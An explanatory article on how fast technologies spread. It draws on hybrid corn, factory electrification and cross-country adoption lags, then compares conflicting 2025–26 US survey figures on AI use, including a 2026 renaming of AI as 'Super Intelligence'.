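# How fast powerful technologies spread, and how their dangers come to be described as close

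## What do "diffusion", "emerging" and "imminent" mean?

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new method or product among people, firms or countries. It usually takes years or decades, and often begins long after the first working version exists. Yet public warnings about powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology, tend to describe their dangers as close. Whether such a warning is right depends partly on how fast the technology spreads, and partly on whether it has to spread to be dangerous.

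One can fairly call the artificial neural network old or new, depending on how one dates it. It is a computer program that learns patterns from examples by adjusting the connections between layers of simple units, and the language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in science*, searched a large index of scientific publications for neural network vocabulary and found 260,459 documents from 1990 to 2018. The technology is therefore more than thirty years old if dated by its research literature. The chatbot ChatGPT, through which much of the public first met a language model, came out in November 2022, and CTV News reported that its maker, OpenAI, passed one billion active users less than four years later. The technology is about four years old if dated by that product, and may be younger still if dated by the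 reorganisation of hospitals or law firms around it.

Edgerton (2008), a historian of technology, found that the X-43A, an experimental high-speed aircraft, was likewise both new and old. The bomber that carried it aloft dated from the 1950s. The X-43A's engine was a variant of the ramjet, which already powered a British anti-aircraft missile designed in that decade. Edgerton argues more broadly that a history of technologies in use has a different timeline from a history of innovations.

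### Four stages

The dates differ because they belong to different stages. Invention is the first working version of a method or capability. Innovation is turning it into a usable product or process. Adoption is the decision of one person, firm or state to use the result, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population over time. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars review recent work, a new version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on the model is an innovation, and diffusion comes when law firms take up the tool en masse. Adoption, in this example, is when the partners of one firm agree to pay for the tool. The adoption lag is the time between an invention and its first use in a given place, and it can differ a good deal between countries for the same invention.

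Evidence about one stage is weak evidence about the next. Arvind Narayanan's lecture slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, pair each stage with a different kind of measurement. Benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, measure inventions. Uplift studies, which compare people's work with and without a tool, measure products. Surveys measure early adoption, and economic indicators measure the later adaptation of organisations and laws. One of his examples is the finding that AI can pass the bar exam. This shows a capability, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, so it does not show whether a practising lawyer can rely on any product made from it.

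People often confuse deployment with diffusion. To deploy a capability is to make it available to users, which can take almost no time with software. A company can add a feature to a chatbot and give hundreds of millions of people access to it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that this is not yet diffusion, which depends on how many people use the feature, for how long and for what. Their example is the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Almost a year after the release of these models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The capability was already available, but its use rose sharply after OpenAI changed the product with GPT-5, which chose between models automatically.

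### Counting users and measuring use

Economists have traditionally measured diffusion as a simple share: the number of adopters at a given date, divided by the number of people or firms that could adopt. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, point out what this share misses. A company counts as an adopter when one employee uses the technology, and it counts exactly the same when all of them do. The missing quantity is intensity of use, or how much adopters use the thing they have adopted. Their illustration is the payment card:

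card transactions per person = share of people with a card × average transactions per cardholder

The share of people with a card measures how far cards have spread. Average use per cardholder measures intensity, and it can keep rising long after nearly everyone has a card. Narayanan draws the same contrast for generative AI, citing figures that 40% of American adults used it, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Both figures are now old, but they show how a technology can look widespread on one measure and marginal on the other.

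Intensity can matter more than the number of adopters. Comin and Mestieri cite Clark's work on cotton mills around 1910, where how intensively spindles and looms were used accounted for most of the difference in productivity between countries. In a later paper, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), they found that over two centuries the adoption lags of poor and rich countries converged, but poor countries fell further behind in how intensively they used the technologies.

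The share of adopters plotted against time usually looks like a stretched S. Few people adopt at first, then adoption accelerates, and then it slows as fewer non-adopters remain. Economists have several explanations for this shape. In epidemic models, people learn about a technology only from those who already use it, so news spreads slowly while there are few users. In other models, firms adopt at different times because they differ in what adoption would cost or earn them. In a third group of models, early adopters try rival options until some of them settle on one, and the rest copy them.

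The S-curve is usually modelled as a logistic curve, which is defined by three numbers: the ceiling, the growth rate, and the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. Growth is fastest on that date. Early growth is nearly exponential and gives almost no information about the ceiling, so a technology that spreads quickly at first may end up being used by everyone or stall at a tenth of the population.

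The S-curve also fits less well when the measure includes how intensively a technology is used. Comin and Mestieri report a test of the logistic curve on 3,921 technology-country pairs, using measures such as cars or computers per person. The curve described the data badly in 53% of them. The largest group of failures came from technologies whose ceiling kept rising, as it can when households that already own a car buy another.

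Some technologies spread across the economy as well as through a population. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, used the term general-purpose technology for one that many industries use, that has room for continual improvement, and that makes research in those industries more productive. They suggested the steam engine and the electric motor as past examples, and semiconductors and computers as examples from their own time. Much of the effect of such a technology depends on complementary change, meaning the new skills, equipment, layouts and rules it needs before it brings benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor classify AI as a general-purpose technology, and their thesis that AI is a "normal technology" starts from that classification.

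### When a technology counts as emerging

Policy documents call technologies in the early part of this course "emerging". Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, found that researchers used the word without agreeing on what it meant. They searched publication titles for the term and its variants and narrowed the 2,201 results to 501 in the social sciences, then to 12 core studies that offered a definition. From these they drew five attributes of an emerging technology.

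| Attribute | Meaning | Core studies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Radical novelty | The technology works on a different basic principle from its predecessors, or serves a new purpose | 2 |
| Relatively fast growth | Researchers, funding, patents or products multiply faster than for other technologies in the same field | 3 |
| Coherence | The technology has an identity separate from its parent fields, and a lasting community of experts | 4 |
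| Prominent impact | The technology could change a field, an industry or the whole economy | 9 |
| Uncertainty and ambiguity | Its outcomes, and their probabilities, remain unsettled | 7 |

Most of these attributes are relative to a field. Wireless communication began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves. It later carried telegraph signals to lighthouses that wires couldn't reach, then voices, and eventually data over Wi-Fi, and each time it was radically novel to its new users. Impact can also be limited to one field, so a diagnostic test that transforms the treatment of one disease qualifies even if nobody outside that specialty notices. Rotolo and colleagues observe that if local impact didn't count, "emerging" would mean almost the same as "general-purpose".

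The last attribute combines two conditions, uncertainty and ambiguity. Under uncertainty, people know the possible outcomes but not how likely each one is. Under ambiguity, they do not know all the possible outcomes either, partly because the technology's uses are still changing and partly because different groups want different things from it.

In their full definition, Rotolo and colleagues also write that the most prominent impact of an emerging technology "lies in the future". They use the term post-emergence for the stage when that impact has arrived and the experts have settled into regular conferences and journals. Someone who calls a technology emerging is therefore claiming that its largest effects have not happened yet, though smaller effects, good or bad, may already be under way.

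Rotolo and colleagues attach no date to this future, but two of the studies they reviewed do. In 2002, Porter and colleagues called a technology emerging if it could gain much greater economic influence within roughly 15 years. In 2011, Stahl called one emerging if it could gain social relevance within 10 to 15 years. These definitions can be checked in a way the others can't, because by about 2017 a technology that Porter's group called emerging in 2002 should have either gained that influence or failed to realise its potential. Such time limits are rare. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Emerging Technology*, a reference page at the University of Cambridge, collects fifteen definitions, including recent ones from the European Commission, the OECD and the World Economic Forum, and only Porter's and Stahl's give a number of years.

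An "emerging" technology also doesn't have to be new. Bianchini and colleagues tested neural networks in science against the five attributes, using publications from 1990 onwards, and concluded that the technology had all five. The World Economic Forum's definition explicitly includes established technologies in new uses. Rotolo and colleagues concede that much depends on the observer, since an analyst may see a technology as on the verge of great economic impact when a scientist thinks its exciting phase is long past.

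### What "soon" refers to

Choosing among these dates and labels is a form of framing, which means emphasizing some features of a subject over others. A news report can accurately introduce the neural network as a product of the 2020s or as the outcome of decades of research, but readers of the two versions might well come away with different ideas of how quickly such technologies develop.

Imminence is the claim that an event is close enough in time to call for action now. It combines an estimate of when the event will occur with a judgement about how long the response will take. The lead time of a protective measure is how long it takes to prepare and spread. A flood ten years away calls for action today if the barrier takes twelve years to build, but a household that can leave within an hour does not need to prepare yet. Two people can therefore agree on when a danger will arrive and still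 disagree about whether it is imminent.

People who say a technology "is coming soon" may mean that a capability will soon exist, that people will soon use it widely, or that it will soon do harm. These claims need different evidence. A benchmark result can be strong evidence of whether a capability exists but may be little help in predicting its use or its harms. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, "What 2026 looks like". By their account, its predictions about the technology proved remarkably accurate, but those about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo himself conceded.

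Their other examples cover both ways of misjudging when a harm will arrive. Many people had described the manipulation of elections with AI as imminent, but in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that it had not materialised, even though the public had access to models that write fluent political text. That judgement is open to dispute, since covert manipulation is hard to observe. The popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, as did the harm that some users suffered from chatbots that flattered and agreed with them. Writers had discussed the mental health effects of chatbots in general terms, by analogy with social media, but it is much easier to anticipate a broad category of harm than the form it will take.

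Only some harms require a technology to be widely used. A few-user risk arises once a single actor or small group has a capability, for example when one well-equipped group learns to make a dangerous pathogen. A wide-use risk arises only when many people use a technology or institutions build it into their work, for example when employers across an economy replace the same kind of worker at once.

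## How long did earlier technologies take to spread, and what slowed them?

Adoption along an S-curve can take a few years or several decades, depending on how steep the curve is. The simplest version of the logistic curve assumes that everyone who could adopt eventually will:

F(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(t − t0)))

Here F(t) is the share of adopters at time t, b is the growth rate, t0 is the date of half adoption, and exp is the exponential function.

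The ratio of adopters to non-adopters, F/(1 − F), equals exp(b(t − t0)), so it grows at a rate of b per year. Between 10% and 90% adoption, the ratio rises 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9. This takes ln(81)/b years, or about 4.4/b, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Hybrid corn spread quickly in Iowa. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) estimated a logistic growth rate (b) of 1.02 for the state, which implies that adoption took 4.3 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its final level. The actual record was similar, with hybrid seed rising from 6% of Iowa's corn acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940.

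Electric motors spread slowly through American factories. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), they made up 25% of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1909 and 78% in 1929. A logistic curve through those two points has a growth rate b of about 0.12 and takes 37 years to go from 10% to 90%. It gives 52% for 1919, close to the true figure of 53%, but 9% for 1899, when the true figure was under 5%. A curve that fits the middle of the process well can therefore still be badly wrong about its start.

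The logistic curve also has no way to begin. Its growth depends on the number of existing adopters, so if there are none, nothing happens. The marketing scholar Frank Bass dealt with this in 1969 by adding a second source of adoption:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The left side is how fast the share of adopters grows, and 1 − F is the share of people who have not yet adopted. The coefficient p stands for outside influence, such as advertising or a government campaign, which affects people whether or not anyone else has adopted. The coefficient q stands for imitation, which has a greater effect as the share of adopters grows. If p is zero, the equation reduces to the logistic curve with b equal to q. If q is zero, adoption is fastest at the start and the curve is not S-shaped.

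Suppose p is 0.01 and q is 0.4. Imitation then overtakes outside influence once 2.5% of people have adopted, and growth peaks after about nine years. Doubling p makes the peak come about two years earlier. An early campaign can therefore speed up the whole process, even if most people copy their neighbours.

### Hybrid corn

To make hybrid corn, breeders fertilise plants with their own pollen for several generations, which produces uniform but weak lines. They then cross these lines to restore their vigour. In 1918 Donald Jones of the Connecticut experiment station suggested a double cross of four lines, which made the seed practical to produce. Griliches fitted a separate logistic curve to the spread of hybrid corn in each of 31 American states. He let the curves' ceilings vary because farmers in some places never planted all their corn with hybrid seed.

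| State | Year when hybrids reached 10% of their ceiling | Growth rate b | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Ceiling (share of corn acreage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Kentucky | 1940 | 0.59 | 7.4 | 90% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 12.9 | 80% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 | 80% |

Georgia started growing hybrid corn twelve years after Iowa because good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s, not because its farmers were slow to decide. A hybrid bred for one growing season and one set of pests often failed elsewhere, so breeders had to develop new hybrids for each region. Griliches therefore called hybrid corn "a method of inventing."

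Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, attributed the order in which regions got hybrid seed to the profits that seed companies expected. The companies went first to places where corn covered much of the farmland. The rank correlation between market density and date of entry was about 0.7. It was about 0.9 when the Southeast was excluded, where public experiment stations had started late and private companies faced obstacles.

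Once hybrid corn seed was on sale, the speed of adoption depended on how much a farmer stood to gain. Hybrids yielded roughly 15% to 20% more than ordinary varieties almost everywhere. That meant 7.5 to 10 extra bushels an acre on land that produced 50 bushels, but only 3 or 4 on land that produced 20. Farmers in the best corn country also tended to plant more acres of corn. Griliches found that these two measures of profitability accounted for much of the variation in how fast hybrids spread and in the share of acreage they eventually reached. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where yields were low and erratic, hybrids levelled off at 30% to 60% of the acreage.

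Even in Iowa farmers were cautious. Almost none of them planted their whole acreage with hybrid seed the first time they tried it.

In *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, Sutch (2008) disputes this account for the earliest adopters. Hybrids yielded at least 1% more corn than ordinary varieties in 164 of 166 comparisons in Iowa's official field trials between 1926 and 1940. But higher yields did not guarantee higher profits, and Sutch argues that hybrids had no clear economic advantage in 1936. He attributes the first wave of adoption to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture, whose head, Henry Wallace, had founded the most prominent hybrid seed company and still had a financial interest in it. One experimental hybrid then withstood the droughts of 1934 and 1936 well, which persuaded more farmers. In terms of Bass's model, Sutch gives p a much larger role.

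Sutch's objection is serious for the years before 1937. It does much less to explain why adoption later ran three times as fast in Iowa as in Tennessee, which profitability still seems to explain better. Griliches conceded that poor corn land and poor farmers occurred together so often that their effects were hard to separate. His best counterexample was the western edge of the Corn Belt, where adoption was slow even though farmers were not especially poor.

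Profit, publicity and imitation can all produce an S-shaped curve, so fitting a logistic curve to adoption data cannot show which of them drove adoption. Griliches described the curve as a way of summarising data. He later wrote that he had not been entirely happy with it, because it made adoption depend on time rather than profitability.

How fast hybrid corn spread also depends on when one starts counting. Iowa's farmers switched in about five years, but breeders and seed companies had needed about eighteen years to reach that point after the double cross. Nationally, Sutch puts hybrid corn's share at 0.1% in 1933 and 96.3% in 1960. Wallace judged the early delay well, writing in 1925 that nobody yet had the seed for sale and that the revolution would come "within 10 or 15 years".

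### Adoption lags across countries

Differences between countries are much larger than those between American states. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and adopted newer ones sooner. Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. The averages for individual technologies ranged from 6 years for the internet to 130 for the mechanised spindles used in cotton mills.

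These lags are estimates, since nobody recorded the first use of a technology in many countries. Comin and Mestieri inferred them from the shape of each country's diffusion curve, which climbs steeply at first and then flattens. If two countries have curves of the same shape but one runs 20 years behind, its adoption lag is 20 years longer. If one country's curve flattens at a lower level after an adjustment for income, its intensity of use is lower. Comin and Mestieri kept only the 65% of estimates that were plausible and precise, but a few of the remaining lags for the telegraph and the mail are slightly negative, which would mean that a country adopted the technology before it was invented.

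| Technology | Invention | Average lag (years) | Lag at the 10th and 90th percentiles (years) | Average intensity of use, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 130 | 58 and 171 | 83% |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 69 | 12 and 114 | 72% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 4 and 92 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 16 and 71 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 6 and 65 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 and 17 | 55% |
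| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 3 and 9 | 47% |

Some countries adopt a technology well before the average lag has passed. A tenth of the countries had the telephone within about four years of its invention, while another tenth waited more than ninety. After a technology arrives in a country, its use there may take decades more to build up.

Comin and Mestieri found that adoption lags converged across countries while intensity of use diverged. For each year later that a technology was invented, its adoption lag was about 1.1% shorter in non-Western countries and 0.8% shorter in Western ones. By the time of the personal computer, late adopters were only a few years behind early ones. But intensity of use in non-Western countries, relative to Western ones, fell by about 0.5% with each later year of invention, which compounds to a drop of nearly 40% over a century.

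When Comin and Mestieri put these trends into a model of economic growth, the modeled income gap between Western and other countries widened by a factor of 2.9 between 1820 and 2000. The actual gap widened by a factor of 3.9.

The trend in intensity is weaker evidence than the trend in lags. Outside the West, the year of invention accounts for 41% of the variation in lags (measured in logarithms) but only 11% of the variation in intensity. In the table, the gap is widest for cars and telephones, both from the late nineteenth century, and narrower for computers. Comin and Mestieri also considered a single break around 1860 instead of a steady decline, but the steady decline fitted somewhat better.

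A 2026 update from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, suggests that the gap in use has begun to close. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo added mobile networks, solar power, wind power and electric vehicles to the list and found an average lag of 41 years, almost the same as before. But they found that for technologies invented after 1990, developing countries were catching up in intensity of use, and had overtaken the advanced economies in using 4G mobile networks.

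This last result rests on only three technologies, the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, and the data count the people a network covers. Someone who lives near a 4G mast but has no phone counts the same as someone who is online all day. The finding is good evidence that companies built networks quickly in developing countries, but weak evidence of how much people there use them.

### How factories electrified

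Long delays also occurred where money and skills were plentiful. American manufacturers had both, and took about four decades to electrify. The economist Paul David's well-known 1990 article on the subject, as recounted in the essay *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, starts with the situation around 1900. Two decades after the invention of the light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical drive.

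In a typical factory, according to Devine, the motors had to replace a system in which one steam engine or water wheel turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning until night, however few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room and sometimes in the whole factory.

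Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. For about a decade, most owners who bought one put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts, so nothing changed on the factory floor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way. The arrangement made sense if cheap water power was available a few miles away, since wires could carry that power to the mill.

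In the 1890s engineers began to use group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. A manager could now run one department at night without turning every shaft in the building. Factories could also have separate wings, which long shafts had made impractical. Group drive typically saved 20% to 25% of the coal, but fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so an owner with a working steam engine had little reason to switch just to save fuel.

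Much larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. With the shafts gone, overhead cranes could move freely, roofs could be lighter, and some new buildings had skylights. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. Many reported gaining 20% to 30% or more in output from the same floor space, machines and workforce.

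Yet unit drive became the most common method only in the 1920s. Devine's account points to several reasons for the delay:

- Each motor had to be strong enough for its machine's heaviest load. The motors for unit drive therefore often had five to seven times the total capacity that group drive needed.
- Toolmakers still designed machines for belts. In 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30% of their products to unit drive, and a textbook from 1928 still described built-in motors as a trend.
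- Cheap power from utilities came late. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves. By 1919 utilities supplied 57%.
- Few owners would scrap equipment that still worked, so unit drive spread largely through new factories. One shoe factory in Maine ran on line shafts until 1962.

To get the gains from motors, manufacturers also needed someone who knew how to reorganise the work. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation for free.

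Productivity gains came long after the first electric motors. Output per hour in American manufacturing grew 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. Output per unit of capital, after falling for decades, rose by half between 1919 and 1929. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) attribute the acceleration after the First World War to a new kind of factory built around electric power.

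The timing fits this explanation well but doesn't prove it. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on how many factories used shafts, group drive or unit drive, so Devine estimated when unit drive spread from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of the utilities.

### Complementary change and the productivity J-curve

Factory owners needed changes such as new buildings, machine tools, power supplies and ways of organising work before they got the full benefit of electricity. The motor was ready long before these were. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David used this history to explain why measured productivity grew slowly in the 1980s while computers were improving quickly. He treated the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current, as the computer's earlier counterpart.

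Later studies of computing found similar delays. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) reviews this work, in which researchers call the inventing of complementary changes "co-invention". In one example, Dranove and colleagues studied electronic medical records in American hospitals. Hospitals in cities with many health IT workers cut their costs, but only after several years, while those without such a workforce nearby still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years after adopting the records.

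The same technology can spread quickly in one use and slowly in another, because some uses need much less co-invention. Agrawal and colleagues also reinterpret a survey of internet adoption at 86,879 American workplaces in 2000. Firms in large cities, where technical experts were easier to find, were more likely to have adopted complex systems for managing customers or resources. Firms outside large cities were more likely to have adopted email and web browsing, which needed little expertise and were most valuable to firms far from their customers and suppliers.

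Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described the delay as a productivity J-curve. Using data on firms in many industries, they found that measured productivity fell in the first years after firms invested in IT and rose later. Part of this comes from how statisticians measure productivity. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of output a day, and it assigns 10 of them to redesign its procedures around new software. Measured output falls to 90 units for the same 100 workers, so productivity appears to drop by 10%. But those 10 workers are producing better procedures, a valuable output that the statistics largely leave out. If output later rises to 120 units, productivity appears to jump, because the statistics also don't count the procedures as an input.

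A J-curve therefore combines a real delay with a measurement error. A fall in measured productivity after firms adopt a technology does not show whether the technology has failed or gains are coming, since firms that reorganise badly will have the same early dip.

Electrification fits the J-curve only loosely. Output per hour of work never fell in the decades before 1919. Output per unit of capital fell by about half between 1879 and 1919, then rose. But more than half of that fall had happened by 1899, when electric motors still drove less than 5% of factory machinery, so electrification cannot have caused most of it. The evidence from factories better supports the simpler claim that the benefits of electrification had to wait until factories were reorganised.

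### What past averages can predict

The figure of around 40 years from this history may not apply to the next technology, because different things can slow each one down. In 1890, the most recent change in factory power had been the switch from water to steam, which Devine notes involved nothing like the redesign of factories that electricity later required. A forecast for electric motors based on that switch would have missed the main thing that slowed their spread.

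Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam brought large productivity gains in Britain only after 1830, decades after its introduction, because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy. Gains from information technology came much sooner. The main cases are steam, electricity and computing, which are too few to establish either a standard delay or a reliable trend towards shorter ones.

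The larger cross-country samples do not show a standard delay either. In Comin and Mestieri's data, a tenth of the lags were 8 years or less and another tenth were 82 years or more. Fink and colleagues calculated that differences between technologies account for 58% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for 28%. A forecast therefore depends largely on which earlier technology is used for comparison. Hybrid corn and factory motors both spread among profit-seeking American producers, but the steep part of the adoption curve took about four years for corn in Iowa and nearly forty for the motors.

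The history is more useful for asking what held each technology back and whether the same obstacle exists now. An Iowa farmer could try hybrid seed on one field with existing equipment, while a factory owner who wanted the full benefit of electricity often had to build a new factory. A technology that people can test cheaply and use with what they already have is more like hybrid seed than factory electricity, at least in its first uses.

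All of these averages also leave out failures. Comin and Mestieri started from a dataset of 104 technologies and kept the 25 that had good records in both rich and poor countries. They assumed these were representative of all technologies of the period, and knew of no more comprehensive data. But a technology that never spread would not have such records. Suppose that four out of ten inventions spread widely, each after 40 years, and the other six disappear. The average lag among the technologies in the history books is 40 years, but a new invention of this kind has only a 40% chance of being in wide use after 40 years. An average taken from successes measures only how long technologies took to spread when they did, so it should not be used as a forecast for one that may never spread.

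Among technologies that spread successfully, the apparent acceleration is partly a product of the data. Fink and colleagues date 4G from its commercial launch in 2009, and their data end in 2023, so no country can have a lag of more than 14 years. Countries that get 4G after 2023 are missing from the average. Fink and colleagues also count 4G from its launch as a finished service but solar power from a 1954 laboratory cell, which helps explain why the average lag is 2 years for 4G and 56 for solar power.

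These problems probably do not explain the whole decline. The same researchers date the personal computer from 1973, and almost every country they could measure had adopted it within 19 years, far faster than the telephone or electricity spread. The data cover enough years after 1973 that much longer delays would have been visible.

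## How widely is AI used, and why do the figures disagree?

Three American surveys from late 2025 put the use of AI at 18%, 41% and 78%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note (Allen, 2026), compares them.

| | Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | Real-Time Population Survey | Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 18% | 41% | 78% |
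| Who answers | Businesses of all sizes | Individuals | Senior executives |
| Unit | Firms, each counted once | Workers | Firms, weighted by number of employees |
| What counts as use | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Generative AI for one's job | Any of seven kinds of AI technology |
| Responses | About 20,000 | 5,000 to 6,000 | 1,032 |

About 18% of businesses used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI (systems that create text, images, audio or video on request) for their jobs, and 78% of workers had an employer that used AI in some form. All three figures could be true at once, but some of the gaps are too wide to be explained by the difference between counting businesses and counting workers.

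### Counting firms and counting workers

Allen reports that 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of the workforce. Estimates of AI use therefore depend heavily on whether firms are weighted by headcount. If nine firms with 10 employees each do not use AI and a tenth firm with 910 employees does, then 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of workers have an employer that uses it.

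*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census and Atlanta Fed figures.

Removing the weights from the Atlanta Fed's figure lowers it only from 78% to 69%, partly because large firms supplied 27% of its responses, about thirty times their share of all firms. But firm size can't explain the rest of the gap either. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in the spring of 2026, less than half the Atlanta Fed's 78%.

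Industry explains more. The economist John Haltiwanger, who has worked with the Census Bureau on these data, discussed them in *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), a Richmond Fed podcast interview. He said that when he and his colleagues looked at a mix of firm sizes and industries like the one in the Federal Reserve banks' surveys, they found similar adoption rates, of 50% to 70%.

This probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it. The highest rates in the working paper's summary are 60% to 70%, weighted by employment, for very large firms in information, professional services and finance. An ordinary sample of employers should show a lower rate.

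Question wording probably explains some of the remaining difference. The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of technologies that included text generation, machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and counted the use of any one of them. On the same weighting, only 54% of workers had an employer that used large language models. The Census Bureau asked a single yes-or-no question about the previous two weeks.

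Allen suggests two further reasons. Census respondents may still think the question is about substantial uses of AI, because its original version was. Senior executives may feel pressure to say their firms use AI.

Two weaknesses of the Census survey matter less than they might seem to. About 10% to 11% of respondents say they don't know whether their business uses AI, but they are still counted in the total. Leaving them out would raise the share using AI only from 18% to about 20%. The survey is also voluntary, and only about a tenth of the businesses contacted in each round reply. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes how statisticians adjust for differences in response by state, industry and size. They cannot adjust for interest in AI, and firms that have it may be more likely to reply.

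*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that businesses employing 41% of the workforce said their workers used AI in their tasks. The Real-Time Population Survey found that 41% of workers used generative AI themselves. These figures conflict, even though they are the same number. If both were exact and covered the same workforce, nearly every worker at those businesses would have to use AI, and almost nobody elsewhere could use it. More likely, many employers don't know that their staff use AI, or some workers count very slight use when they answer for themselves.

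### What the Census series can and cannot show

The U.S. Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI every two weeks since September 2023, when 3.7% said they used it. By the autumn of 2025 the share had reached about 10%. The question at first covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", so a furniture maker whose office staff drafted emails with a chatbot could reasonably answer no. The Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) includes this restriction in its title.

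A government shutdown then stopped the survey from October 1 to November 13, 2025. When collection resumed on November 17, the question was now whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions", and the first result was 17.3%. The old series had been growing by about a third of a point a month, so most of the seven-point jump must have come from the new wording. Allen's industry figures are further evidence of this. Reported use in manufacturing rose from about 5% to about 12%, which suggests many manufacturers were using AI in the office and not on the production line.

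The series is easy to misread. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management used it for a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". Use among firms with at least 250 employees had slipped from about 14% to 12%. Willison (2026) redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Use among these firms, measured with the new question, had climbed from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October. Because the wording changed, we can't say exactly what happened in late 2025, but the dip did not begin a lasting decline.

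The rate for all businesses reached 24.6% in the survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026. It rose 7.3 points in under eleven months, compared with 3.9 points in the last full year of the old question, but its relative growth was 42%, compared with 68%. Adoption therefore appears to be speeding up in percentage points and slowing down in relative terms, though neither comparison is reliable because the two questions measure different things.

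Use also remained uneven. In May 2026 it was about 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail. In October it was between 21% and 24% among firms with fewer than 50 employees. Haltiwanger concluded that AI had taken off in some important parts of the economy but was not yet everywhere, which a fully diffused general-purpose technology would be.

### When the survey stopped saying "artificial intelligence"

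The question changed again in the autumn of 2026, this time for political reasons. On September 29 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434 "to replace the term 'Artificial Intelligence'" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026) with "Super Intelligence", or SI. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order applies to agencies' websites, reports, correspondence and other documents that are not statutes. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using the old term.

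The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, meaning machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. The order defines the term broadly enough to include a program that predicts a shop's sales. A headline saying that a quarter of American businesses use Super Intelligence would be accurate under that definition, but it would badly mislead readers who took the term in its usual sense.

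In the survey that began on October 19, 2026, the Census Bureau started asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", explaining in brackets that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. It also replaced examples of broad techniques, such as machine learning and voice recognition, with business uses, such as customer service agents and pricing. The grander name might lead some users to answer no, while the more familiar examples might lead others to answer yes. Because both changed at once, the results don't show how much each affected the answers.

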